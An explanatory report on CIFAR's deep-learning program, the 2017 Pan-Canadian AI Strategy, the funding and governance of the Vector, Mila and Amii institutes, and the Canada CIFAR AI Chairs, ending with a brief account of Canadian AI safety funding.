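# CIFAR's Learning in Machines and Brains Program and the 2017 Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

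## The CIFAR program and the 2017 decision to fund a national strategy

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a Toronto non-profit that brings together researchers from different countries and disciplines to work on one broad question for years at a time. Its money comes from governments and private donors. One of its groups, Learning in Machines and Brains (LMB), included the computer scientists who developed deep learning, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. In March 2017 the Canadian government put CIFAR in charge of a $125 million national program, the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, to recruit and train AI researchers and to support institutes in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. (All sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.)

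Ottawa decided both to spend money on AI and to have CIFAR administer it. The program's reputation explains the second decision much better than the first. CIFAR's usual account, that patient support for an unfashionable idea led to a national strategy, is partly right but merges the two decisions.

### CIFAR and its first AI program

John Leyerle, dean of graduate studies at the University of Toronto, began campaigning in 1978 for a Canadian centre for basic research across all disciplines. CIFAR was founded in August 1981 and opened in 1982, according to its *Our Story*. Its first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, started in 1983. *It's only impossible until it's not*, CIFAR's fortieth-anniversary timeline, places the program's achievements over the following decade in computer vision and knowledge representation (ways for software to store facts and reason with them).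 Research on neural networks, which later became deep learning, was at most one part of the program.

That strand belonged to Geoffrey Hinton, a British researcher who seems to have joined CIFAR in 1987, just after he moved from the United States, where he had been at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Sandusky (2024) gives that date in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, an article for CIFAR itself. However, CIFAR's timeline puts Hinton in the first cohort of 1983, and Smith (2017), in *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence*, describes the 1983 group as built around him.

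CIFAR says that it recruited Hinton to Canada. Hinton also gave a political reason for the move in an April 2017 Taipei Times article about Canada's AI plans. He said that staying in the United States would have meant taking research money from the Reagan administration, which was secretly backing the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The two explanations are compatible. In Toronto, he had grants from CIFAR and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the federal agency that funds most university science.

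CIFAR's support for AI goes back to 1983 but may not have been continuous. The timeline implies that the first program lasted about a decade. If so, roughly another decade passed before CIFAR started its next AI program.

### The 2004 program

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. During training, an algorithm changes the strength of the connections until the network gives the right answers on a large set of examples. A deep network has many layers, and each can detect more abstract patterns than the one before. Most AI researchers in the early 2000s thought this approach was a dead end. They changed their minds in the late 2000s and early 2010s, when better algorithms, faster computers and larger datasets made it work. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error guided by rewards, was a separate tradition, and its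 Canadian centre was Edmonton.

Hinton went back to CIFAR in the early 2000s to propose a new program with collaborators including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and David Fleet. They wanted to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in a similar way. CIFAR agreed, and the program began in 2004 as Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for its first ten years.

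Yann LeCun of New York University also joined. He, Hinton and Bengio later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Sandusky lists Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov among the other early international members, and Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas among the Canadian ones. The members also included neuroscientists, psychologists, physicists and engineers.

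CIFAR does not date the change of name on its program page, but the new name probably came with the program's 2014 renewal or soon after. According to CIFAR's 2024–25 impact report, Hinton led the program under the old name until 2014. A biography of Bengio from June 2014, in Acadia University's *Deep Learning*, still has the old name, and Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* shows a meeting under the new one in December 2015. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

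CIFAR's initial backing was small, at $400,000 according to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Yoshua Bengio honored with the Turing Award*. Members mostly gained time and each other's company. CIFAR funds its programs for five years and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, a long commitment to an idea that most of the field had written off. Members met regularly and by invitation only. Joelle Pineau of McGill University told Jezer-Morton, on becoming a fellow, that the money let her try riskier projects that ordinary grants would be unlikely to cover. The program also ran a summer school from 2005. The first had 28 students, chosen by competition, and the school now has more than 2,700 alumni.

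The evidence for how much the program mattered to the science is mainly testimony from people whom CIFAR supported. Hinton called the program "crucial" in a 2014 interview with CIFAR's magazine, quoted in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019). But outsiders were also crediting the program well before CIFAR had a national strategy to defend. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014), a magazine profile of Hinton, describes how he founded the group with a little CIFAR money when the rest of academia was largely uninterested.

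### From the sale of Hinton's company to Budget 2017

In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old startup that Hinton had founded with two graduate students. *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022), the fullest independent account of the strategy's origins, treats the sale as a sign of how much American companies now wanted Canadian researchers. Foteini Agrafioti, who ran the Royal Bank of Canada's AI lab, told Hemmadi that these companies hired away students and professors and that "the exodus" began.

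Others described the same problem at the time. Tiff Macklem, then dean of the University of Toronto's business school, complained to the Taipei Times that Canada was "not really reaping the benefits" of decades of public investment. Doina Precup of McGill told Smith in 2017 that three years earlier she would not have advised her doctoral graduates to look for research jobs in Canada. Cameron Schuler, executive director of the Edmonton institute, said it had trained students for 15 years without places in Canada for them to go. None of them gave a count of departures, so the size of the exodus is uncertain, but policymakers almost certainly knew about the concern.

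The federal government was already funding deep learning by then. In September 2016 the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a federal program for universities, gave $93.6 million to the Université de Montréal and two affiliated schools, Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal. That was three quarters of what the national strategy would receive six months later.

Meanwhile, university administrators and executives from startups and large corporations were lobbying Ottawa for AI programs. Also in 2016, according to Sandusky, Hinton and other leading figures in Canadian AI advised CIFAR and the government as they developed the strategy. David McFarlane, then director of policy to the innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, remembered little resistance. He told Hemmadi that the rest of the world was starting to notice AI, Canada had a lead, and the government wanted to keep and attract the best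 people: "Out of all of the innovation work, it was an easy one to back." It was harder to accommodate "active regional lobbies" while still presenting one national program. The government settled on three hubs: the new Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton.

The March 2017 budget included $125 million for the strategy and, separately, $35 million over five years to renew CIFAR's own funding. Neither sum was large by the standards of that budget. Research Money's *Budget 2017 Innovation Measures* lists $1.26 billion for the Strategic Innovation Fund, which finances business projects, and $950 million for the "superclusters", regional alliances of companies and universities. The Institute for Quantum Computing, by contrast, got $10 million. The AI funding was a small expense for the government but very generous for a single research field, which may be part of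 why McFarlane found it easy to back.

CIFAR had five years to spend the money, the first phase of the strategy. An overview document, CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, sets out four goals:

- more outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates in Canada;
- connected centres of scientific excellence in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto;
- international leadership in thinking about the economic, ethical, policy and legal consequences of AI;
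- a national research community in the field.

The main instrument for the first goal was a set of funded research chairs, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

Commercialization, or turning research into products and companies, is not among the four, but ministers plainly hoped for it. Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the news release for Vector's launch on 30 March, promised to make Canada a leading destination for companies that want to invest in AI. The government also argued in the budget document, quoted by Canadian Underwriter, that a larger supply of AI talent would help businesses bidding for an AI supercluster. McFarlane defended the emphasis on research by saying that AI in 2017 was still "largely academic", apart from Google distinguishing cat videos from dog videos, and that other federal programs have since financed companies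 that use AI.

CIFAR calls the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy the world's first national AI strategy. Hemmadi, who is independent of CIFAR, also describes it this way and says that China, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union followed. However, the United States government had published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October 2016, so Canada's funded national program was first only if a plan for coordinating federal research does not count as a strategy. In its March 2017 release, the Department of Finance did not call the Canadian strategy the world's first.

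### What the program's reputation explains

The accounts that connect the program most directly to the strategy come from CIFAR. Elissa Strome, the CIFAR executive in charge of the strategy, says in *The Leading Edge* (Voinigescu, 2018) that the institute's record of supporting AI research made it "the obvious choice" to deliver the strategy. Bernstein (2018), CIFAR's president at the time, wrote that the government "naturally turned to CIFAR". Both had an interest in saying so. More importantly, both were explaining why CIFAR got the job, so neither remark is evidence that Ottawa would have ignored AI without the program.

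The fear of losing talent is the best-supported explanation for why Ottawa acted. OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* summarizes the government's reasoning that Canadian talent was in high demand around the world and that the activity had to stay in Canada for the country to benefit. McFarlane said much the same five years later. This explanation also fits the timing. The program had been running for nine years when Google bought Hinton's company, and Ottawa had not produced a national AI strategy in that time. The change after 2013 was that rich foreign companies were competing for the researchers.

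The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. Hemmadi reports that executives lobbied, but does not say which of them asked for what, or whether ministers were already persuaded. Regional pressure had a clearer effect on the strategy's design, and helps explain why there are three institutes rather than one. The 2016 Montreal grant is evidence against a strong version of CIFAR's account, because Ottawa put substantial money into deep learning without needing CIFAR to administer it.

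The program still helps explain the decision, though indirectly. The government could worry about losing AI talent only because Canada had some, and the program had helped keep neural network research going there when few others would pay for it. A November 2017 panel, summarized in Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Artificial Intelligence and Discovery Science* (2017), credited early support from both CIFAR and NSERC, even though Bernstein was its keynote speaker. Bernstein himself gave the universities "great credit". Luck also played a part, since Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who is central to the Edmonton institute, left the United States for the University of Alberta in 2003, around the time of the invasion of Iraq and a year before Hinton's program began.

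Sutton's case also weakens the argument based on who led the institutes. Voinigescu points out that current and past LMB members led all three, with Zemel in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and Sutton in Edmonton. That shows how much CIFAR's network overlapped with Canada's leading AI researchers. But these were the most prominent researchers in their cities, so any government setting up institutes there would probably have chosen them.

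The evidence that CIFAR was chosen as administrator for its reputation is much stronger, and it doesn't come only from CIFAR. The government also gave this reason in the budget, calling CIFAR "a leader in the area of artificial intelligence" and making it responsible for the funds. Practical reasons probably mattered too, though this is an inference and not something McFarlane told Hemmadi. CIFAR already received federal money and had fellows in the competing cities, which would have been useful to a government trying to satisfy regional lobbies with one program.

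"Naturally turned to" may also understate CIFAR's own part. If Sandusky's order of events is right, CIFAR was working on the strategy with the government in 2016, months before the budget named it as administrator, and so helped design the program it was chosen to run.

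## The three institutes: Vector, Mila and Amii

Mila in Montreal and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton were already established research centres when the federal government chose its three hubs. Toronto had Hinton and a strong university department, but no institute. The Vector Institute opened there on 30 March 2017, eight days after the federal budget. Bankers and startup founders did much of the work to set it up, and companies still pay a large part of its costs.

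### How Toronto got an institute

Most of what is known about Vector's origins comes from its founders. *The Vector Institute at five* (Balakrishnan, 2022) presents their recollections, gathered over 15 months of interviews. Jordan Jacobs, an entrepreneur and co-founder, said that Hinton and other Toronto researchers had already proposed something similar and "no one cared." In 2016 the group tried again, meeting weekly across the hall from Hinton's office at the University of Toronto.

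Their model was the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, an independent research centre in Waterloo, Ontario. An AI equivalent would let local companies work with people from Hinton's lab, and would create jobs to keep promising graduates in the city. They needed money, and in July 2016 Brendan Frey, a Toronto professor who also ran the startup Deep Genomics, made the case for the institute to about 30 top executives. He spoke on the dock at a cottage in Muskoka, north of Toronto, owned by Don Walker, chief executive of the car-parts maker Magna. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau also made an appearance.

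Frey thought the sums business people had been suggesting were much too low. He told them one of his doctoral students had just gone to Google for a million dollars a year, half in cash and half in stock. Few Canadian companies would pay that for one new graduate, but several could share the cost of an institute.

In October 2016 the group found a fundraiser in Ed Clark, a former head of TD Bank who was advising Ontario's premier, Kathleen Wynne. Tomi Poutanen, another co-founder and a former student of Hinton's, met Clark at a conference of the Creative Destruction Lab, a startup program, where Poutanen was explaining neural networks. One more meeting convinced Clark, and within a week Jacobs was pitching to the Ontario government. Clark also phoned the heads of some of Canada's largest companies and told them, as Jacobs remembered it, "You have to sponsor this."

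Vector opened about five months later. Since the idea had failed before, Clark's contacts were probably a large part of why it succeeded this time, although companies were also far more interested in deep learning by 2016 than a few years earlier.

The founders' photograph from the launch shows ten people. Seven were researchers: Hinton, Frey, Richard Zemel, Raquel Urtasun, Sanja Fidler, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud. The others were Jacobs, Poutanen and Clark. Hinton, Frey and Zemel had all belonged to CIFAR's program, but CIFAR plays no part in the account the founders gave Balakrishnan. In June 2017, Jacobs went further and told Henderson (2017), in *Vector Institute aims to play key role in Canada's bid*, that Vector could claim the idea for the federal strategy. That is hard to reconcile with CIFAR's account of its own role, and both organizations had an interest in taking credit.

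### Vector's money

Ontario pledged $50 million to Vector at the launch, and more than 30 companies together committed over $80 million over ten years, according to Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017). Reports differ on the federal share, which came out of the strategy's $125 million. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Vector aims to build an AI supercluster* (2017) put it at up to $40 million. Finance minister Bill Morneau gave a range of $40 million to $50 million at the launch, according to University of Toronto's *Toronto's Vector Institute officially launched*.

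Companies could sponsor Vector at four levels. Platinum sponsors committed $5 million each, gold sponsors $2.5 million and silver sponsors $500,000, while bronze sponsors, mostly startups, paid a renewable $20,000 a year. The newswire version of the release lists 31 sponsors, whose commitments total $80.1 million if the bronze sponsors stay for the whole decade. Vector's own copy also lists Google, at $5 million. By June, Henderson reported 34 companies and close to $90 million.

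These pledges add up to at least $170 million, but the usual figure for Vector's founding is $135 million. The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. Vector describes the $135 million as total commitments over its first five years, while the companies pledged their money over ten. Half of the corporate total is $40 million to $45 million. Adding Ontario's $50 million and a federal share of $40 million to $50 million gives $130 million to $145 million. This is a reconstruction, but it can explain the $135 million without assuming that any pledges went unpaid.

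Ontario's contribution is more confusing. Balakrishnan reports that the province cut an original five-year allotment of $30 million to $10 million in 2019, and later raised its total to $60 million with a $50 million allotment. But Ontario had promised $50 million at the launch. A provincial spokesperson said that the $50 million was partly to "establish operations", which would be an odd purpose for new money in Vector's sixth year. Most likely, the $50 million was the launch pledge and the $30 million was a separate grant, which the province cut by two thirds. If so, the province left most of its funding in place rather than restoring it after a cut. Either way, by 2022 it had allocated more than it promised at the launch, and Vector had recorded about $45 million in revenue from Ontario grants.

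According to Vector's accounts, its revenue was $33.6 million in the year to March 2022, up from $14.9 million in its first year. Governments provided about three fifths of this, with $11.3 million from Ontario and nearly $9.4 million from the federal government. Companies contributed nearly $9.7 million, down from $11.1 million the year before.

In June 2023, Ontario promised the Vector Institute up to $27 million more through its Critical Technology Initiatives program (Vector Institute, 2023). According to its audited statements, Vector held $46.7 million in cash and short-term investments in March 2025, about $5 million less than a year earlier. That would cover well over a year of spending at the level of its 2022 revenue, even without new grants.

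### What the sponsors get

Clark told Balakrishnan that large companies would contribute something because an institute was good for Canada, but would sooner or later ask, "What do I get out of it?"

Vector's sponsors mostly get access to people. They can send staff to courses and workshops, recruit from Vector's students, and book individual meetings with researchers about specific technical problems. Vector held 32 of these meetings in the year to March 2022, fewer than one for each of the 45 companies then backing it. It also works with sponsors on larger projects, such as helping BMO, one of Canada's big banks, analyze market sentiment by scanning financial news sites and building a database of more than 182 million finance terms and their contexts. Sponsors can also experiment on Vector's computers, which in 2022 had more than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural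 networks.

Vector told Balakrishnan that "any IP created at Vector is Vector's" and that sponsors get no rights to it, though critics doubt that this keeps the benefits in Canada. Vector also does not sell consulting by the project, but its research advice is not very different, since Garth Gibson, its chief executive at the time, presented it as an alternative to hiring McKinsey.

Most of the large sponsors seem to think the arrangement is worth paying for. In 2022 Vector announced that 24 of its 38 founding sponsors would stay until 2027, for about $40 million. Vector had moved its bronze sponsors to one-year deals without funding in 2018, and of the 26 paying sponsors that were eligible to stay, only two declined. Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* still lists 21 of the 24 companies that joined at the top three levels at the launch, all except Shopify, Intact and Manulife. The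 next round of renewals, due in 2027, will be a better test, because companies can now buy capable AI models off the shelf and may have less need of an institute to explain the research.

### Who runs Vector

Vector is an independent non-profit corporation with an unpaid board. It works with universities but does not admit students or grant degrees, and its faculty members hold university posts. Clark has chaired the board from the start. The only other original members still on the board are Michael Serbinis, a health-technology entrepreneur, and Chaviva Hosek, CIFAR's president until 2012.

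Vector has had three chief executives. Gibson, a computer scientist, arrived from Carnegie Mellon in January 2018, according to Research Money, and left five years later. Tony Gaffney followed, and became special adviser to Clark in March 2025, as Vector Institute's *CEO Update* (2025) announced. Glenda Crisp, who took over that April, came from Thomson Reuters and had earlier been chief data officer at TD, according to Vector Institute (2025). Both companies are platinum sponsors of Vector. The move from an academic to someone who has spent a career on the customers' side suits an institute that puts more and more of its effort into getting companies to use AI.

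Daniel Roy leads the scientific side as research director, and Pascal Poupart joined him as interim research director in January 2026. Hinton was chief scientific adviser at the launch.

### Mila and Amii before and after 2017

Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, which predates Vector by about two decades. In 2017 it was still the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a centre at the Université de Montréal with Bengio as director. Mila and Vector both specialized in deep learning, while Amii specialized in reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's field.

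Alberta has funded Amii since 2002, according to the Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* (2026). Amii therefore owes its start to the province, and CIFAR, whose program began in 2004, can take little credit for it. The case for CIFAR's influence is stronger for Mila in Montreal, because Bengio took part in the program, although Mila also predates it.

The national strategy gave these two institutes new money and a national role. Amii was still part of the University of Alberta in March 2017 and already had research partnerships with companies such as the Royal Bank and the Edmonton firm ISL Engineering. Amii said in its release on the strategy that the federal funding would help it keep and recruit researchers, train more students and work more with industry. Sutton welcomed the commitment to build on "this strong base".

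If Vector's share of the strategy was $40 million to $50 million, at most $85 million remained for Mila, Amii and CIFAR's national activities. But Montreal had other funding. Henderson reported in June 2017 that Quebec was putting $100 million into university AI research, and Montreal's universities already had their $93.6 million federal grant. Although neither sum was only for Mila, together they were larger than the whole national strategy. Element AI, a startup that Bengio had co-founded, had also just raised $135 million in private money. The strategy probably mattered less to Montreal than to Edmonton, where Henderson found that major announcements had yet to come.

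Both institutes have since changed their leadership. At Mila, Valérie Pisano is chief executive, Hugo Larochelle is scientific director, and Bengio is founder and scientific adviser. Cam Linke runs Amii, and Sutton is its chief scientific adviser. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, so each of the three institutes has had a Turing Award winner as its leading scientist. Cameron Schuler, who was Amii's executive director in 2017, is now Vector's chief commercialization officer.

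| | Vector | Mila | Amii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2017 | 1990s | About 2002 |
| City | Toronto | Montreal | Edmonton |
| Research focus | Deep learning and other machine learning, with a large health group | Deep learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Main funders | Federal government, Ontario, more than 30 companies | Federal government, Quebec | Federal government, Alberta |
| Present role | Research and training; helping companies and hospitals to use AI | Research and training; federal work on open-source AI | Research and training; national AI literacy program; AI in Alberta's public services |

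### Federal money since 2021

The strategy's first phase paid the institutes mainly for research and training. In Budget 2021 the government committed $443.8 million to a second phase, including $20 million for each of the three institutes. They now receive the strategy's federal money through two channels. CIFAR administers the funding for talent and research, which includes the AI Chairs. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for the strategy, directly administers the funding for commercialization. At Vector, the commercialization funding pays for programs such as FastLane, which helps startups turn AI research into products.

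CIFAR kept control of the research money, but ISED did not route the newer commercialization money through it. This makes sense if the government chose CIFAR in 2017 for its knowledge of researchers, which is less useful for judging business programs.

Balakrishnan calls the $60 million a ten-year allocation, but the institutes seem to have had to spend it sooner. According to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, Vector's agreement would have ended in 2025–26, but a March 2025 amendment extended it by a year and added money from the Fall Economic Statement. The institutes' funding extension totalled $24 million.

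In AI for All, the national AI strategy it released in June 2026, the government set aside $130 million for commercializing AI research, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). That is more than twice the institutes' $60 million from Budget 2021, although some of the new money will support "founders-in-residence", who build startups on research ideas. The government also promised about 70 more AI Chairs.

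Mila and the venture capital firm Inovia launched the Venture Scientist Fund, which aims to raise US$100 million and back at least 55 startups from any of the three institutes. If it raises the money, the fund would address a gap left by grants, because companies need investors once their founders leave the lab.

### The institutes' new tasks in 2026

The government has also begun to give individual institutes national responsibilities. Mila is responsible for the open-source AI part of AI for All, which concerns models that anyone can typically download, change and use for free. It is working with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In September Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, said that Mila would get funding "in the tens of millions" but would not give a final number. Pisano confirmed that negotiations were continuing, according to McLauchlan's *Mila negotiating new federal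 funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*.

Quebec's support for Mila is more conventional. In February 2026 the province gave the institute $36 million to strengthen its university network and to train and attract researchers (Mila, 2026). The money comes from Quebec's five-year innovation strategy, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila's AI research*.

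Amii provides the training resources for the federal government's $13 million National AI Literacy Initiative, which Solomon launched in Edmonton on 9 September (Nichols, 2026, *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative*). The free courses are for up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). If the courses reach everyone, the funding comes to about $12 a person, which is enough for online material but not for much teaching.

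Amii had experience to offer, though how much depends on how its reach is measured. McLauchlan reported in June that Amii's literacy program was working with about 125,000 students. A month later, Amii's *Putting Alberta's AI Advantage to Work* (2026) counted 1.2 million people "impacted" by its literacy programs, a much looser measure.

Alberta is now paying Amii to bring AI into government as well as business. In July 2026 it promised $50 million over five years from five ministries: $15 million each from technology and advanced education, $10 million from social services, and $5 million each from health and schools. The province says it has invested about $100 million in Amii since 2002. Swensrude (2026), in *Province's $50M for Amii to spur commercialization, adoption*, reports that the new $50 million roughly equals everything Alberta had given before. The two figures are consistent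 if the province's $100 million includes the new grant, in which case Alberta would be spending about as much in five years as it did in the previous 24.

Alberta wants any intellectual property created with provincial funds, including this money, to be owned and commercialized in the province, a condition that Vector's early sponsors did not face. It plans to use its new Intellectual Property Office for this. Two months earlier, the province had also announced $10 million over three years for a Health Innovation Lab. Amii will run the lab, which will support up to 12 projects a year (Thomas, 2026, *Alberta to Support Launch of Innovation Lab Targeting New AI-Powered Health Solutions*).

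Vector's recent federal grants are for narrower work. It received $3.5 million for HealthSpark, a program that gives health-care startups training and engineering help. In May 2026 it was one of 13 organizations sharing nearly $16.5 million for AI adoption and new products in the Toronto area (Government of Canada, 2026). The federal government is also funding a larger national project, research computing clusters at Mila and Vector, under agreements that run to 2028–29. Vector's cluster, Killarney, is open to researchers across Canada and has tripled the computing capacity available to them in a year, according to Vector's annual report.

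## The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

CIFAR set aside $86.5 million of the strategy's first-phase budget of $125 million to recruit and keep AI researchers, according to Mann's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs* (2018). In the second phase, the government reserved $162.2 million of the $443.8 million for the same purpose, as Hemmadi reported in *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed pan-Canadian AI strategy* (2023). A chair is a research grant, rather than a job, for someone who has a post at a Canadian university or is about to take one.

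### How a chair works

The three institutes choose the candidates, and an international scientific advisory committee reviews them. In 2018 the committee's members came from Stanford and Princeton, as well as from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook, which were competing for the researchers the chairs were meant to keep in Canada.

Universities employ the chairs, and each chair is affiliated with an institute, which need not be in the same city. Davidson's *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (2026) lists Amii chairs at universities in British Columbia, Saskatchewan and Ontario. Because the institutes nominate the chairs, they also have a say in what kind of research the program supports. Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, told Hemmadi for *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (2026) that the institute has lately looked for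 people outside computer science who can bring AI to their own fields. Amii's new chairs in May 2026 included a biologist, a cognitive scientist and a specialist in AI policy.

A term lasts five years, and CIFAR can renew it for another five. The money pays for the direct costs of research, such as equipment and graduate students' salaries, plus a personal stipend. One renewed chair told CIFAR (2025) that hosting visiting researchers at Vector led to collaborations in new directions.

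CIFAR announces the funding as a total for each group, so only averages are available. The first 29 chairs shared $30 million, or just over $1 million each. The 42 researchers appointed or renewed in May 2026 shared $24 million, or about $570,000 each, which is roughly $115,000 a year. The average may have fallen because nearly half of the 2026 awards were renewals, or because CIFAR was dividing the last $24 million of its $162.2 million.

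Neither amount could match a technology company's salary. The average chair in the first group received about as much in total as Google was paying Brendan Frey's former student each year. The freedom to build a research group is more of an attraction. When ISED surveyed the chairs for its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 85% named the flexibility to recruit researchers and students as a benefit, more than named any other.

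Roger Grosse's chair is an example. Grosse, a machine learning researcher with a doctorate from MIT, was already working in Toronto in 2017 and was one of Vector's founders. Vector nominated him, the committee reviewed the nomination, and CIFAR named him in its first group of chairs in December 2018. He remained a professor at the University of Toronto. When CIFAR presented the chairs in Montreal, he praised the government for having "the courage to fund fundamental machine learning research" and said he valued the freedom to go in new directions.

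In April 2023 Grosse was one of seven Vector researchers to receive the first renewals of the second phase, according to BetaKit's *CIFAR names eight new AI chairs*. The renewal should fund him until 2028. CIFAR now lists him as affiliated with the American AI company Anthropic as well as with Toronto and Vector. The program did not recruit him to Canada, though it may have helped to keep him there.

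### How many chairs there are

In 2018 CIFAR expected to appoint 50 chairs. The first 29 worked at nine universities, including six at McGill, according to McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs*. Nine of the 29 were women, a high share for computer science. The Logic's *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs* reports that CIFAR then added 17 more. This brought the total close to the original goal. By the end of the first phase, CIFAR had more than twice as many chairs as planned.

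| Date | Chairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 29 | Mann |
| After the next round | 46 | The Logic |
| 2021–22 | 113 | ISED |
| 2022–23 | 121 | ISED |
| 2023–24 | 129 | ISED |
| 2024–25 | 126 | CIFAR |
| May 2026 | 143 | Davidson |

The target for the second phase was 135 chairs by 31 March 2026, and CIFAR probably missed it by a few weeks. It reached 143 only with the appointments of 21 May. Davidson's list of names has 22 new chairs and 20 renewals, while BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid "global war" for talent* gives 20 new chairs and 22 renewals. Either way, CIFAR had just over 120 chairs before the announcement, unless a dozen or more left at the same time.

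CIFAR created six more chairs in October 2026, one of them for Eva Portelance, according to HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026). McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, from November, also mentions six new chairs, including AJung Moon and David Meger. These are almost certainly the same six. UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026) reports the appointment of Peter West, who is probably another of them. If nobody has left since May, the total is now 149.

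The program has done much better against its target for students. ISED counted 254 graduates supervised by chairs in 2022–23 and 310 the year after, compared with a target of 160 for March 2026. CIFAR beat the target so early and by so much that it was probably too low to be a useful test. The count also leaves out where the graduates went. Since the strategy was meant to stop the loss of talent, the share who stayed in Canada would be a better measure than the number who finished.

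### Do the chairs keep people in Canada?

The most direct evidence is ISED's survey, which 72 of 120 chairs answered. Of these, 61% had considered a research position abroad, including 21% who had also looked at other positions in Canada. Without CIFAR's support, 42% said their research would not have happened, and about half said the scope, quality or timing of their research would have been affected.

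The answers are consistent with the program working, but they would probably look much the same if it made little difference. ISED asked only people who had accepted a chair, so the survey missed anyone who turned one down and went abroad. Those who replied also benefit from the program and have an interest in its survival. And respondents who considered a job abroad did not necessarily have an offer or intend to take one.

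Most importantly, there was no comparison group. AI professors in Canada without a chair may have thought about leaving just as often and stayed anyway. A better study would follow the nominees the advisory committee narrowly rejected and see how many left. That group would be small but similar to the chairholders. ISED acknowledged that the many other federal AI programs made it hard to isolate the strategy's effect.

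The appointments give somewhat firmer evidence on recruitment. Half of the first group were taking their first faculty positions in Canada. In the May 2026 group, Jocelyn Chen and Erin Grant came to the University of Alberta from New York University, and Russell Dinnage came from Florida International University. The chair was seldom the only reason for such moves. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who came to Toronto after a doctorate at MIT, told Mann that the political climate had mattered to her, and that she mentioned Canada's stricter gun laws when hiring doctoral students from abroad. CIFAR no longer lists her as a chair.

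The program's effect on retention is harder to judge. Michael Bowling, Patrick Pilarski and Richard Sutton led DeepMind's Edmonton office until the company closed it, and all three are still at the University of Alberta with renewed chairs. But Sutton was there long before the program existed and may well have stayed without it.

It would help to know how many chairs have left. In its June 2026 strategy, the government says the program has funded more than 150 researchers since it began. If the true figure is close to 150, very few have given up their chairs, since 143 were active in May. However, "more than 150" is too vague to establish how many have left, and a researcher can leave the program without leaving the country.

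The chairs probably help Canada recruit researchers, especially younger ones who need money to start a lab. The case that they keep established professors from leaving is much weaker.

### The move into AI safety

AI safety, research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, was not a prominent subject when CIFAR presented the first chairs. At that meeting, Yoshua Bengio said there was "no clue whether it will take decades or centuries" to get close to human-level intelligence. Bengio, now a chair, has since given a TED talk on the catastrophic risks of AI and founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that works on safer AI systems. David Duvenaud, a Vector researcher whose chair CIFAR renewed in May 2026, also works on AI safety.

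People interviewed by ISED said that five years of stable, flexible funding let researchers take up new topics quickly, and they gave AI safety as the example. In the survey, 65% of chairs said that CIFAR's networks or programs had influenced the direction of their work. Neither finding shows how many chairs moved into safety because of the program. Bengio, one of the best-known scientists in the field, probably didn't need a CIFAR grant to change subject.

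CIFAR also runs a research program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies risks from advanced AI. ISED leads the program and CIFAR administers it, according to CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*. Two chairs, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal, co-direct it. The program covers malicious use of AI and a broad range of unintended harms. For example, one team, which includes Wenhu Chen of the University of Waterloo, works on reducing dialect bias in AI.

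The program's first Catalyst Grants, which give short-term support to new collaborations, came in June 2025. In February 2026 CIFAR committed $1 million to a global AI safety initiative, and in March it awarded just over $1 million for research on safety problems that are both social and technical. Each sum is about twice the average amount a chair received in May. Recipients of CIFAR's AI Catalyst grants have had to work with a chair, so if the safety grants have the same rule, some of this money also supports the chairs' research.

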